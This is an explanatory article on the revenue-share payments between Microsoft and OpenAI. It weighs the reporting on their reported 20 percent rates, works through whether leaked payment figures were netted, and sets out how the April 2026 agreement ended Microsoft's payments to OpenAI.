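# Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI

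## What did Microsoft and OpenAI pay each other for?

Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, have been business partners since 2019. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, rents it computers, and holds a licence to use and resell its models. Each company also agreed to pay the other part of what it earned from those models. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent, called here the OpenAI-to-Microsoft share. Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, called here the Microsoft-to-OpenAI share, are less widely known. Microsoft reportedly paid OpenAI about 20 percent of its revenue from the search engine Bing and from Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses and developers access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The Microsoft-to-OpenAI share ended with an agreement that the companies announced in April 2026.

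### The bargain behind the payments

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months examining whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI and decided that it had not. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of what Microsoft got for its money. It lists investments of $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024.

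Published totals for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI differ slightly. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives $13.75 billion, citing press coverage. The commonly cited $13 billion is the amount Microsoft committed, and it had paid $11.9 billion of that by the time of its 2026 annual filing, according to *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, an article on the Polish technology site CentrumXP. The article also puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27 percent, worth about $135 billion.

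In return for Microsoft's money, OpenAI had to run everything on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. When Microsoft (2023) announced its third round of investment, it described Azure as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for research, products and the API, through which other companies pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software. In January 2025, Microsoft reduced this exclusivity to a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, but the API remained exclusive to Azure until the April 2026 agreement. So for most of the partnership, a business that wanted OpenAI's models from one of the big cloud companies had to buy them from Microsoft.

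Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions. The right to sell products based on that property changed from contract to contract. The CMA found that Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising the technology under the 2019 agreements. The 2021 agreements also gave OpenAI some right to commercialise it, on terms that the CMA redacted. By January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, each company could sell independently, subject to restrictions that are also redacted. From then on, both companies sold the same models, often to the same kind of customer.

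### Three flows of money

| Flow | Who pays | What sets the amount | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure bills | OpenAI pays Microsoft | How much computing OpenAI uses | Servers to train and run its models |
| OpenAI-to-Microsoft share | OpenAI pays Microsoft | Reportedly 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue | Microsoft's backing, as part of the investment deal |
| Microsoft-to-OpenAI share | Microsoft paid OpenAI, until 2026 | Reportedly about 20 percent of revenue from Azure OpenAI Service and Bing | Probably the right to earn money from OpenAI's models |

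OpenAI pays Microsoft for Azure servers, which it uses to train new models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. In the early years little cash changed hands. The 2019 deal included so many Azure credits that OpenAI could train its models on Microsoft's machines practically for free, the technology news site The Information reported from internal data. FTC staff use the term "circular spending" when a cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer must spend much of the investment on that company's cloud. OpenAI's Azure bills later became very large, and in October 2025 it announced that it had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

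OpenAI pays Microsoft both a share of its revenue and its Azure bills, so the two are easy to confuse. An Azure bill rises with the computing that OpenAI uses, even if no customer pays for the result, while the revenue share rises with OpenAI's sales, even if those sales make no profit. Microsoft's accounts do not help outsiders separate the two. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*, the $24.1 billion that Microsoft booked from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 covers both.

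OpenAI pays Microsoft this share even though it already pays for its servers, and news reports explain the share differently. In June 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft had the right to a cut of some of OpenAI's direct sales because its servers power OpenAI's business. TechCrunch connected the share to Microsoft's investment instead, in an article that appears as AI News' *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025). The second explanation fits better with a joint statement with OpenAI in February 2026, in which Microsoft (2026) said the arrangement had "always included sharing revenue from partnerships between OpenAI and other cloud providers". If the share were a charge for using Microsoft's servers, it would be strange for Microsoft to collect it on business that OpenAI does with Amazon. It looks more like a return on the investment, taken from revenue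 rather than profit.

Less is publicly known about the third flow, the share Microsoft pays OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged in January 2025 that revenue sharing agreements "flow both ways", but gave no rate and named no product. Those details come from journalists' unnamed sources. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, by the technology writer Ed Zitron, quotes a passage from The Verge that describes all three flows: Microsoft receives 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT and the API, bills OpenAI for inference, and pays OpenAI 20 percent of Microsoft's revenue from Azure OpenAI Service. TechCrunch's source said that Microsoft also shares revenue from Bing.

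### One model, two sellers

Suppose that two insurance companies want the same OpenAI model to summarise claims, at a time when both revenue shares were in force.

The first insurer opens an account with OpenAI and buys API access.

1. The insurer's software sends each claim to the model and gets a summary back.
2. OpenAI charges for the amount of text going in and out, and the insurer pays OpenAI.
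3. OpenAI counts the payment as revenue and owes Microsoft 20 percent of it.
4. The model ran on Azure, so Microsoft also bills OpenAI for the inference.

Microsoft therefore earns money twice from a sale that OpenAI made.

The second insurer already keeps its data on Azure and would rather deal with Microsoft, so it signs up for Azure OpenAI Service.

1. The insurer's software sends its claims to a copy of the model that Microsoft offers. Microsoft's documentation, which the FTC staff quote, promises "the same models as OpenAI" along with extras such as private networking and content filtering.
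2. Microsoft charges for the use, and the insurer pays Microsoft.
3. Microsoft counts the payment as revenue and owes OpenAI about 20 percent of it.
4. Microsoft is running its own service on its own servers, so presumably it bears the cost of the inference and OpenAI gets no bill.

The two insurers may notice little difference, but the difference matters a lot to Microsoft and OpenAI, because whichever company signs the customer collects the whole price and passes a fifth to the other. It also affects how big each business looks from outside. Microsoft's sales include the second insurer's spending, and at most a fifth of that spending reaches OpenAI.

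Bing is a less obvious case because its users don't pay for access to a model. Microsoft earns money from advertisers instead, and by late 2023 it was placing ads inside Bing Chat, the search engine's built-in chatbot, which it later renamed Copilot. OpenAI's models help attract the audience that advertisers pay to reach, so Microsoft also makes money from OpenAI's technology here, though less directly. A contract that gives OpenAI a share of such earnings could reasonably include Bing.

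It is unclear how much of Bing's revenue the share covered. TechCrunch's source spoke of about 20 percent of "the revenues from Bing", which taken literally means all of Bing's revenue. Zitron wrote more cautiously of "some percentage". Bing had sold search advertising for more than a decade before it used any OpenAI model, so a share of all its revenue would be much larger than a share of the chatbot's revenue. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models in the Copilot assistants it sells for office work and programming, but reports of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI mention only Azure OpenAI Service and Bing, so it is uncertain whether any Copilot revenue counted.

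### Gross and net shares

When two companies owe each other money, the debt can be stated as gross or net. The gross share is what one company owes the other before deducting what it is owed in return. The net share is the OpenAI-to-Microsoft share minus the Microsoft-to-OpenAI share.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In one period, OpenAI sells $1,000 of subscriptions and API access, and Microsoft sells $200 of products that count towards its own payment. Both revenue-share rates are 20 percent.

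- OpenAI's gross share to Microsoft is 20 percent of $1,000, or $200.
- Microsoft's gross share to OpenAI is 20 percent of $200, or $40.
- The net share is $200 minus $40, or $160, which OpenAI pays to Microsoft.

If the companies settle only the difference, OpenAI pays $160 and Microsoft pays nothing. OpenAI is still $40 better off because of Microsoft's revenue share, but that share appears only as a smaller payment from OpenAI.

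This can mislead anyone who tries to work out OpenAI's revenue from what it pays Microsoft. Dividing the gross share of $200 by 20 percent gives $1,000, which is correct. Dividing the net share of $160 by 20 percent gives $800, which is too low by exactly the $200 that Microsoft sold. In general, when both rates are 20 percent,

net share = 0.2 × (OpenAI's sales − Microsoft's sales),

so the calculation recovers the difference between the two companies' sales and not OpenAI's sales alone. The problem is a practical one. Zitron made this kind of estimate in November 2025 from leaked payment figures, and was careful to call his results minimums. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, drawing on TechCrunch, describes those same figures as net.

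### Why would an investor pay the company it invested in?

Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of revenue, although one might expect all the payments to go to Microsoft. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, supplied its servers and held a licence to its technology.

Microsoft's payment was most likely a royalty, a fee for each sale that depended on OpenAI's technology. A publisher pays an author in the same way, even after paying an advance. This interpretation has decent support. The CMA describes "mutual revenue-sharing provisions from the commercial use of OpenAI's IP", which links the payments to the use of intellectual property. Zitron refers to possible "royalty payments" when he discusses OpenAI's cut of Microsoft's sales, and both products in the reports earn money with OpenAI's models. But the CMA's phrase covers payments in both directions, and OpenAI is unlikely to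 owe a royalty on its own technology. A royalty would therefore explain only what Microsoft paid, and Microsoft's investment would have to explain the share it received from OpenAI.

The history of the licence supports the same conclusion. In 2019, only Microsoft was responsible for selling OpenAI's technology. Whatever the exact terms were then, OpenAI would probably have wanted a share of Microsoft's sales because it would have had few of its own. Once OpenAI could sell the technology itself, the royalty partly compensated it for customers who chose Azure OpenAI Service but might have signed with OpenAI directly.

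Microsoft's own explanation in January 2025 was less specific. It said that sharing revenue in both directions ensured that both companies "benefit from increased use of new and existing models". In another invented example, a customer will spend $100 on a model. If the customer buys from OpenAI, OpenAI keeps $80 after paying Microsoft's share, and then has to pay Azure for inference. If the customer buys from Microsoft, OpenAI gets $20 and has no inference bill. OpenAI therefore does better by making the sale itself if the inference bill is under $60, and better if Microsoft makes the sale when the bill is over $60. Without the Microsoft-to-OpenAI share, OpenAI would get nothing from the Azure sale, so it would have a reason to compete with Microsoft for every customer it could serve at a profit.

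## Who reported that Microsoft pays OpenAI, and how good is the evidence?

Microsoft and OpenAI have both confirmed that Microsoft shared revenue with OpenAI, but only a few news reports give the rate or scope of the share. These reports differ on which products it covered, and most rely on one or two anonymous sources.

### Altman's remarks to staff

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about the company's income at an all-hands meeting on 12 June 2024. The Information reported the same day that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) had reached $3.4 billion. It wrote in a follow-up newsletter that 5 percent of this was "OpenAI's cut of revenue from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI cloud service". Its reporters presented the figure as surprisingly low. Most people they had talked to assumed that Microsoft was a critical contributor to OpenAI's sales.

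Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI On Pace For $3.4 Billion in Annual Revenue, CEO Says* (2024) relies on Bloomberg's own source for the meeting, one person who asked for anonymity to discuss internal communications. According to this person, Altman said that about $3.2 billion came from OpenAI's own products and services, and that OpenAI was on track to make about $200 million more by offering its models through Azure. On its own, that wording could mean that OpenAI sold its models on Azure and kept the proceeds. The Information's word "cut" makes it clearer that Microsoft made the sales and passed on part of the money. Neither outlet reported the percentage.

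An OpenAI spokesperson told The Information that its figures were "inaccurate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI revenue doubles to $3.4 billion in six months, report says*. This is a weak denial because the spokesperson did not say which figures were wrong or whether they were too high or too low, and did not dispute that OpenAI received money from Azure sales. Altman was in a very good position to know about that money, so the main risk is that someone misheard him or passed on his remarks imprecisely.

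### Official statements in 2025

Microsoft acknowledged in a blog post on 21 January 2025 that it and OpenAI share revenue with each other, 15 months before the companies announced the end of Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. In its annual report of 30 July 2025, Microsoft told investors that it and OpenAI "have reciprocal revenue-sharing arrangements". The annual report is stronger evidence than the blog post, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in its annual report.

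Few people noticed the earlier disclosures, and even some professional readers of filings missed them. In *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI, but disclosures still fall far short*, Usvyatsky and McKenna (2025) at first wrote that Microsoft had never mentioned a revenue-sharing agreement in a filing or public statement before 28 October 2025. They added an update after a reader pointed them to the July annual report, though the January blog post was earlier still. They also complained that Microsoft had not explained what the arrangement consisted of. They noted that Microsoft referred to "reciprocal" arrangements in its annual report but to a "revenue share agreement" when describing its new contract with OpenAI in October, and they could not tell whether the change had any legal significance.

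OpenAI also acknowledged income from Microsoft, though less directly. On 9 June 2025, a spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI had reached $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, excluding licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, Zitron takes this licensing revenue to be OpenAI's 20 percent share of Microsoft's sales. He is probably right, since a royalty on sales is a common way to charge for a licence, but the phrase could also cover a fixed fee. OpenAI's published revenue figures are not all comparable, because Altman's total in 2024 included the money from Azure and the figure given to CNBC left it out.

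### The source of the 20 percent figure

The Verge reported the 20 percent rate for Azure OpenAI Service, citing "sources who are familiar with the arrangement". The article dates from no later than 20 June 2025 and is also on Digitpatrox as *Inside Microsoft's complicated relationship with OpenAI*.

The Verge's report is the best evidence for the rate. More than one source tied an exact percentage to a named product. The sources also distinguished the payment from OpenAI's own 20 percent share and from its inference bills, so they are unlikely to have confused the two 20 percent figures. But The Verge described them only as familiar with the arrangement, which could mean people at either company or outside advisers, and it cited no contract.

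### The November 2025 leak

On 12 November 2025, Zitron published figures from documents he had viewed, showing OpenAI's quarterly revenue-share payments to Microsoft and its spending on inference. He had discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. Their refusal proves little, because companies often decline to discuss leaks whether or not the figures are right.

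The figures Zitron published from the documents were for payments to Microsoft. He quoted The Verge for the share of Azure revenue that Microsoft pays OpenAI. He gave no source for Bing, writing only that Microsoft "appears" to share some Bing revenue. He listed both as income that his estimates of OpenAI's revenue might be missing.

TechCrunch followed on 14 November with a report based on Zitron's figures and one unnamed source of its own. The Decoder summarised the report as saying that Microsoft sends OpenAI roughly 20 percent of its revenue from Bing and Azure OpenAI Service, and that the leaked payments are net. Both claims came from TechCrunch's source, not from the leaked documents, which is easy to miss because coverage of the leak presented them alongside figures from the documents.

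The other evidence on netting is mixed. Zitron did not describe the payments as net. He later added a note that the figures use accrual accounting, which records an amount in the quarter it relates to, even if the cash moves later. Accrual figures can be either gross or net, so the note does not show which these are.

Netting could explain why Zitron's estimates of OpenAI's revenue were well below the figures other outlets had reported, but so could a rule that exempted some of OpenAI's sales from the share. However, The Verge wrote that Microsoft pays its 20 percent "directly to OpenAI", which sounds like a separate payment. The two accounts could both be true if the companies paid each other separately and Microsoft tracked only the difference in its internal figures. Netting is therefore plausible, but the only direct evidence for it is one person's statement.

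### The April 2026 announcement

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI". OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* contains the same sentence. The words "no longer" imply that Microsoft had been paying a share, so both companies have publicly acknowledged the payment, but neither named a rate or a product.

Microsoft's next annual report, *Annual Report 10-K* (2026), is consistent with the announcement. Its paragraph about OpenAI no longer contains the word "reciprocal", and the report states only that Microsoft "will continue to receive revenue-sharing payments".

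### Which products did the share cover?

Every detailed account except one says Microsoft shares revenue from Azure OpenAI Service. The accounts disagree mainly about Bing. The Information and The Verge mentioned only Azure. Zitron also included Bing but didn't state its rate, and TechCrunch's source gave a rate of about 20 percent for both.

The reports that mention only Azure do not rule out a share of Bing's revenue. The Information was writing about just one source of OpenAI's income, and The Verge may have described only the part of the contract that its sources knew about.

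Altman's remarks in June 2024 are harder to reconcile with a large payment from Bing. The two amounts that Bloomberg Law reported, $3.2 billion from OpenAI's products and $200 million from Azure, add up to the full $3.4 billion. Bing earns billions of dollars a year from advertising, so a fifth of its revenue would have been too large to be hidden by rounding. If Altman's figures were roughly right and complete, either the share covered only a small part of Bing's revenue or Microsoft did not owe it at the time.

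An April 2026 article suggests why Microsoft might have owed nothing for Bing in some years. It is on Digitpatrox, which also carries The Verge's earlier article, and it probably comes from The Verge too. According to the article, the new agreement ended two payments, the 20 percent share of Azure OpenAI revenue and a revenue share that depended on Microsoft's search and news advertising revenue growing by 15 percent a year.

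Microsoft publishes a growth rate for that business, after subtracting what it pays other companies to send it search traffic. It reported 20 percent for the year to June 2025 and, in its 2026 report, 12 percent for the following year. If the contract used this measure, Microsoft would have owed the advertising share for the first year but not for the second. A condition like this could explain why some well-informed people mentioned Bing and others left it out. No other outlet seems to have reported such a condition, though, so it needs confirmation.

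Unlike the other reports, *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*, Martindale's article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, describes the payment that ended as a share of what Microsoft makes from Copilot. That may be a mistake, but Microsoft also uses the Copilot name for more than one product. Its 2026 annual report counts the free chatbot, formerly Bing Chat, with Bing under search advertising, and the paid office assistant under office products. Martindale's account overlaps with the reports about Bing if he meant the free chatbot, but no other report supports it if he meant the paid assistant.

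### Did the Musk trial reveal the terms?

A lawsuit gave outsiders another chance to learn the terms. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and also named Microsoft as a defendant. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026 and made public many depositions, internal emails and presentations.

News coverage of this material does not include the rate of the Microsoft-to-OpenAI share or the revenue it applied to. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents before the trial. Its long account covers Microsoft's investments, its licence and its power to block major decisions at OpenAI, but not its revenue-share payments to OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that the exhibits omit the terms, because GeekWire was writing a history of the partnership and had little reason to discuss a royalty rate.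 GeekWire also noted that the exhibits were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims, and that the public version of at least one email had its numbers redacted.

Quartz (2026) reported that Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified at the trial that Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI. That is money Microsoft received, so it does not show how much Microsoft paid OpenAI.

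The second is a 20 percent figure in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* says the memo projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's investment, with a 20 percent annual increase from 2025. That figure is a growth rate for the projected return and is unrelated to either company's revenue share, though both shares are reportedly also 20 percent.

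### How well supported is each claim?

Several outlets have published the 20 percent rate for Azure, but only The Verge and TechCrunch appear to have reported it separately. Zitron took it from The Verge, and the April 2026 article on Digitpatrox is probably The Verge's own work. The Verge and TechCrunch agree on the rate, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has publicly disputed it.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
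|---|---|---|
| Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of revenue | Microsoft in January 2025; both companies in April 2026 | Officially confirmed |
| The share covered Azure OpenAI Service | The Information, The Verge and TechCrunch | Strong, but unofficial |
| The rate for Azure was 20 percent | Several unnamed sources at The Verge; one at TechCrunch | Good, but unofficial |
| The share covered some Bing revenue | Zitron, who did not say how he knew; TechCrunch's source | Moderate |
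| The rate for Bing was about 20 percent | TechCrunch's source | One source |
| The payments in the November 2025 leak were net | TechCrunch's source | One source |
| A share depended on growth in search advertising | The April 2026 article on Digitpatrox | One source |
| The share covered Copilot | Martindale | One source, at odds with the rest |

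## How much did Microsoft pay?

Microsoft probably paid OpenAI a revenue share of about $200 million in 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft far more, $17.2 billion in 2025 for computing and everything else. Only two figures for Microsoft's revenue-share payments come fairly directly from OpenAI. The rest are calculated from other numbers and do not all agree.

### Two direct figures

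According to Bloomberg Law's account of Altman's remarks, OpenAI was earning about $200 million a year from Azure in June 2024. The Information's figure was 5 percent of $3.4 billion, or $170 million. Rounding could explain the difference, since a true figure of about $185 million would fit both reports. If the revenue share was 20 percent, Microsoft was selling $850 million to $1 billion of OpenAI's models a year through Azure.

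Both amounts are annualized, but because June is mid-year, the total for 2024 would have been close to the June pace if sales grew steadily.

Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. At a 20 percent revenue share, that implies about $1.5 billion of Microsoft sales. The payment figure comes from OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in June 2026 and which the Financial Times verified.

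Zitron does not call the $303 million a revenue share or explain what it was for, so it could include other payments. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* counts it as part of OpenAI's revenue. That is a reasonable inference, but it goes further than Zitron's report.

If the $303 million was the revenue share, Microsoft's payment was about 50 percent above its mid-2024 pace. OpenAI's total revenue grew much faster, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Microsoft's payment therefore fell from 5 or 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue to a little over 2 percent.

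### A check from Azure sales

In May 2026, The Information published new estimates of what Microsoft had earned from OpenAI's technology. According to a summary by Nayar (2026), *Microsoft's OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years*, the estimates include $1.5 billion from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models through Azure in 2025. A 20 percent share of that is $300 million, almost exactly the amount in the audited accounts.

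The match suggests that the $303 million was the revenue share and that the rate was 20 percent. However, the two figures may not be independent, because The Information based its estimates partly on OpenAI's private financial documents. If its reporters found Microsoft's payment in those documents and divided it by 20 percent, the two figures would necessarily match.

If Azure sales account for about $300 million of the $303 million, Microsoft could have paid only a few million dollars for Bing in 2025, or a little more if The Information rounded its sales figure up. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by TechCrunch's source that Microsoft shared about 20 percent of Bing's revenue. Microsoft may have paid for Bing in some way that the $303 million does not include.

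The Information estimated that Microsoft had made more than $30 billion from OpenAI's technology and spending. Nayar reports that the total covers 2023 to 2025 and that about $23 billion of it was OpenAI's rent for Azure servers. That leaves around $7 billion for everything else, which is a rough ceiling on Microsoft's payments to OpenAI over those years.

Copilot and similar products were the second-largest source of this revenue, so Azure sales of OpenAI's models must have made up less than half of the $7 billion. Microsoft's payments for Azure sales over the three years were therefore probably below about $700 million, a fifth of $3.5 billion. This is consistent with payments of $200 million in 2024, $300 million in 2025 and a smaller amount in 2023.

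OpenAI's own sales to businesses were nearly $2 billion in 2025, not much more than Microsoft's $1.5 billion. But after giving Microsoft a 20 percent share, OpenAI would keep about $1.6 billion of its own sales, before paying for inference, and would receive $300 million from Microsoft's sales.

### The quarterly payments to Microsoft

The November 2025 leak covers seven quarters of money going the other way. Zitron divided each payment by 20 percent to estimate OpenAI's revenue.

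| Period | Paid to Microsoft ($ million) | OpenAI revenue implied at 20 percent ($ million) | Inference on Azure ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–March 2024 | 77.3 | 386.5 | 546.8 |
| April–June 2024 | 109.5 | 547.5 | 748.3 |
| July–September 2024 | 139.2 | 696.0 | 1,005 |
| October–December 2024 | 167.8 | 839.0 | 1,467 |
| **2024** | **493.8** | **2,469** | **3,767** |
| January–March 2025 | 206.4 | 1,032 | 2,075 |
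| April–June 2025 | 248.3 | 1,241.5 | 2,947 |
| July–September 2025 | 411.1 | 2,055.5 | 3,648 |
| **January–September 2025** | **865.8** | **4,329** | **8,670** |

The implied revenues are much too low. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, according to both earlier news reports and the audited accounts, but the payments imply only $2.47 billion. For the first half of 2025, The Information reported revenue of $4.3 billion, but the payments imply $2.27 billion. OpenAI's payments were about 13 percent of its revenue in 2024 and under 11 percent in the first half of 2025, although the rate was supposed to be 20 percent.

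If the leaked payments are net, as TechCrunch's source said, Zitron was right to call his estimates minimums. He divided the payments by 20 percent, so each dollar that Microsoft deducts from OpenAI's payment lowers the estimate by five dollars. That dollar is also income for OpenAI, and if OpenAI owes no share on it, the estimate misses it too and is six dollars too low in total.

### Does netting explain the gap?

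This gives a way to test the claim that the payments are net. If netting fully explains the gap between OpenAI's actual and implied revenue, the gap should be six times Microsoft's payment.

The same calculation can be written as a formula. Let R be OpenAI's total revenue, M what Microsoft paid OpenAI, and N the net payment in the leak. Assume that R includes M, and that OpenAI does not have to give Microsoft 20 percent of money that Microsoft has just paid it. OpenAI then owes 20 percent of R − M, and Microsoft subtracts M from that:

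N = 0.2(R − M) − M

Solving for M gives

M = (0.2R − N) / 1.2

For 2024, 20 percent of $3.7 billion is $740 million. Subtracting the leaked $493.8 million leaves $246.2 million, and dividing by 1.2 gives about $205 million, close to the $200 million Altman mentioned.

| Period | OpenAI revenue, R | Leaked payment, N | Microsoft's payment if netting explains the gap, M | Direct figure for M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
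| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $493.8 million | $205 million | About $200 million, annualized in June |
| January–June 2025 | $4.3 billion | $454.7 million | $338 million | $303 million for the whole year |

Altman's remark can also be compared with the quarter in which he made it. The Information calculated that $3.4 billion a year meant $283 million in the latest month. Three such months total $850 million, for which the formula gives a Microsoft payment of about $50 million, or $200 million a year. The next quarter fits less well. The New York Times reported revenue of $300 million for August 2024, which gives a payment of only $34 million for the quarter. Small errors in monthly revenue greatly change these quarterly estimates, so the full-year result is more reliable.

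The formula gives $338 million for the first half of 2025, more than the $303 million in the audited accounts for the whole year. If Microsoft paid evenly through the year, it would have paid about $150 million by the end of June, less than half the formula's figure.

An error in the $4.3 billion figure is unlikely to be the cause, because the audited total for 2025 leads to the same problem. With revenue of $13.07 billion and a payment from Microsoft of $303 million, OpenAI's net payment for the year should have been about $2.25 billion. It had paid $866 million by the end of September, so it would have owed almost $1.4 billion for the last quarter alone. To owe that much, it would have needed at least $6.9 billion of revenue in the quarter. That leaves less than $1.9 billion for July to September, so sales would have had to fall in the summer and then more than triple.

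Netting can therefore explain the 2024 figures but not the 2025 figures, at least on these assumptions.

### Why might 2025 not fit?

OpenAI may not have owed a share on all its revenue. The Information wrote in 2024 that Microsoft was entitled to a cut of "some of" OpenAI's direct sales, which would allow for exceptions. If Microsoft paid about $150 million in the first half of 2025, OpenAI's net payment should have been about $680 million, some $225 million more than the leak shows. To explain the difference, the contract would have had to exempt about $1.1 billion of revenue, a quarter of OpenAI's total for those six months.

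The audited accounts show one sum that might have been exempt, the $867 million that OpenAI received in 2025 from SoftBank, a Japanese investor in the company. But no source reports that this money was exempt, and it would be too little to explain the gap even if all of it had arrived by June. An exemption would also have had to have a much smaller effect in 2024, because netting alone explains nearly all of that year's gap.

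Another possible explanation is that each payment in the leak relates to OpenAI's sales in the previous quarter. The payments for the first half of 2025 would then be those listed for April to September, which total $659.4 million, and the formula would give $167 million for Microsoft's payment. That is plausible as half of $303 million. But the same shift reduces the 2024 result from $205 million to $98 million, about half the direct figure, so a one-quarter delay doesn't fit both years. It also conflicts with Zitron's note that the amounts belong to the quarters in which he lists them.

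The inference figures suggest that the two leaks may also classify money differently. According to the November 2025 leak, OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in 2024, but its audited cost of revenue, which would normally include inference, was only $2.65 billion. The same leak shows $8.67 billion of inference by September 2025, while the audited accounts show $6.05 billion of cost of revenue paid to Microsoft in the full year. OpenAI may record some inference elsewhere, for example under research or marketing.

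If the companies' records differ on inference, they could differ on the revenue share too. The $303 million might then be only part of what Microsoft paid. OpenAI could have recorded the rest as a reduction in its costs, or Microsoft could have deducted a payment for Bing that OpenAI did not record as money received. No source reports either arrangement.

Alternatively, the leaked payments may never have been net, and the 2024 match may be a coincidence. Exempt revenue would then have to explain the entire gap, about $1 billion in 2024 and $1.9 billion in the first half of 2025. The 2024 match is evidence for netting because the formula produces Altman's number without using any information about Azure sales. But it is only one match, and something besides netting must have reduced the payments in 2025.

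### What Microsoft's filings add

Microsoft's filings contain much larger numbers, but neither revenue share can be separated out from them. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments". At the end of June, OpenAI had yet to pay $6.0 billion that Microsoft had already counted as revenue.

Most of the $24.1 billion was almost certainly for computing. OpenAI's audited accounts divide the $17.2 billion that it paid Microsoft in calendar 2025 as follows:

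- $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron thinks is most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models
- $6.05 billion for cost of revenue
- $527 million for sales and marketing
- $42 million for general and administrative expenses

The revenue share is not listed separately here either. Even at the full 20 percent, before subtracting anything Microsoft owed, it would have been about $2.6 billion, or 15 percent of the total. The November 2025 leak suggests the actual amount was lower.

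Microsoft's payments to OpenAI are even harder to find. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI makes OpenAI a related party under accounting rules, which Microsoft cites as its reason for disclosing the revenue and the debt. It does not disclose how much it paid OpenAI. Microsoft says its cost of revenue includes royalties, so the payments may be there, mixed with data centre costs and many other expenses. If Microsoft instead subtracted them from the $24.1 billion, nobody could tell from the total, because $300 million is little more than 1 percent of it.

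Analysts have used the $24.1 billion mainly to work out how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI. Zitron calculates in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI* that it was about 7 percent of Microsoft's revenue for the year. Bloomberg estimated that it was about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI sales, assuming those sales were roughly $34 billion. That would leave about $10 billion from all of Microsoft's other AI customers. That remainder includes both Azure OpenAI Service and the Copilots, so the estimate sets only a very loose limit on the sales that Microsoft had to share.

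OpenAI brought Microsoft another $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). By then Microsoft had stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, so there should have been no payments to subtract for new sales. But the $10 billion covers everything Microsoft earns from OpenAI, and OpenAI's computing costs can raise it even if the revenue share does not.

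## What did the payment mean for the 2025 and 2026 renegotiations?

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI probably mattered little in the 2025 talks, when OpenAI wanted to reduce the tens of billions of dollars it expected to owe Microsoft. They mattered more in 2026, because the April agreement ended both the payments and Microsoft's exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models.

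### What OpenAI wanted in 2025

At the start of 2025, both revenue shares were due to last until the contract ended in 2030. In January, Microsoft listed them among the "key elements" that would stay in place, along with its access to OpenAI's technology and Azure's exclusive right to the API.

By May, OpenAI was telling investors that the percentage of revenue it shared with Microsoft would fall by at least half by the end of the decade, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to cut Microsoft revenue share after restructuring, The Information reports* (2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Reduce Revenue Sharing With Microsoft*, which draws on the same report in The Information, puts the new figure at 10 percent by 2030, covering all of OpenAI's partners, including Microsoft.

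In September, The Information reported a lower target for the revenue share of roughly 8 percent by the end of the decade, which would let OpenAI keep more than $50 billion it would otherwise have paid Microsoft by 2030. In return, Microsoft would get a third of the restructured OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*.

These figures were OpenAI's own forecasts, which it gave to investors while it was still negotiating. They cover only the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. News coverage of the plans appears to have included no target for Microsoft's payments to OpenAI.

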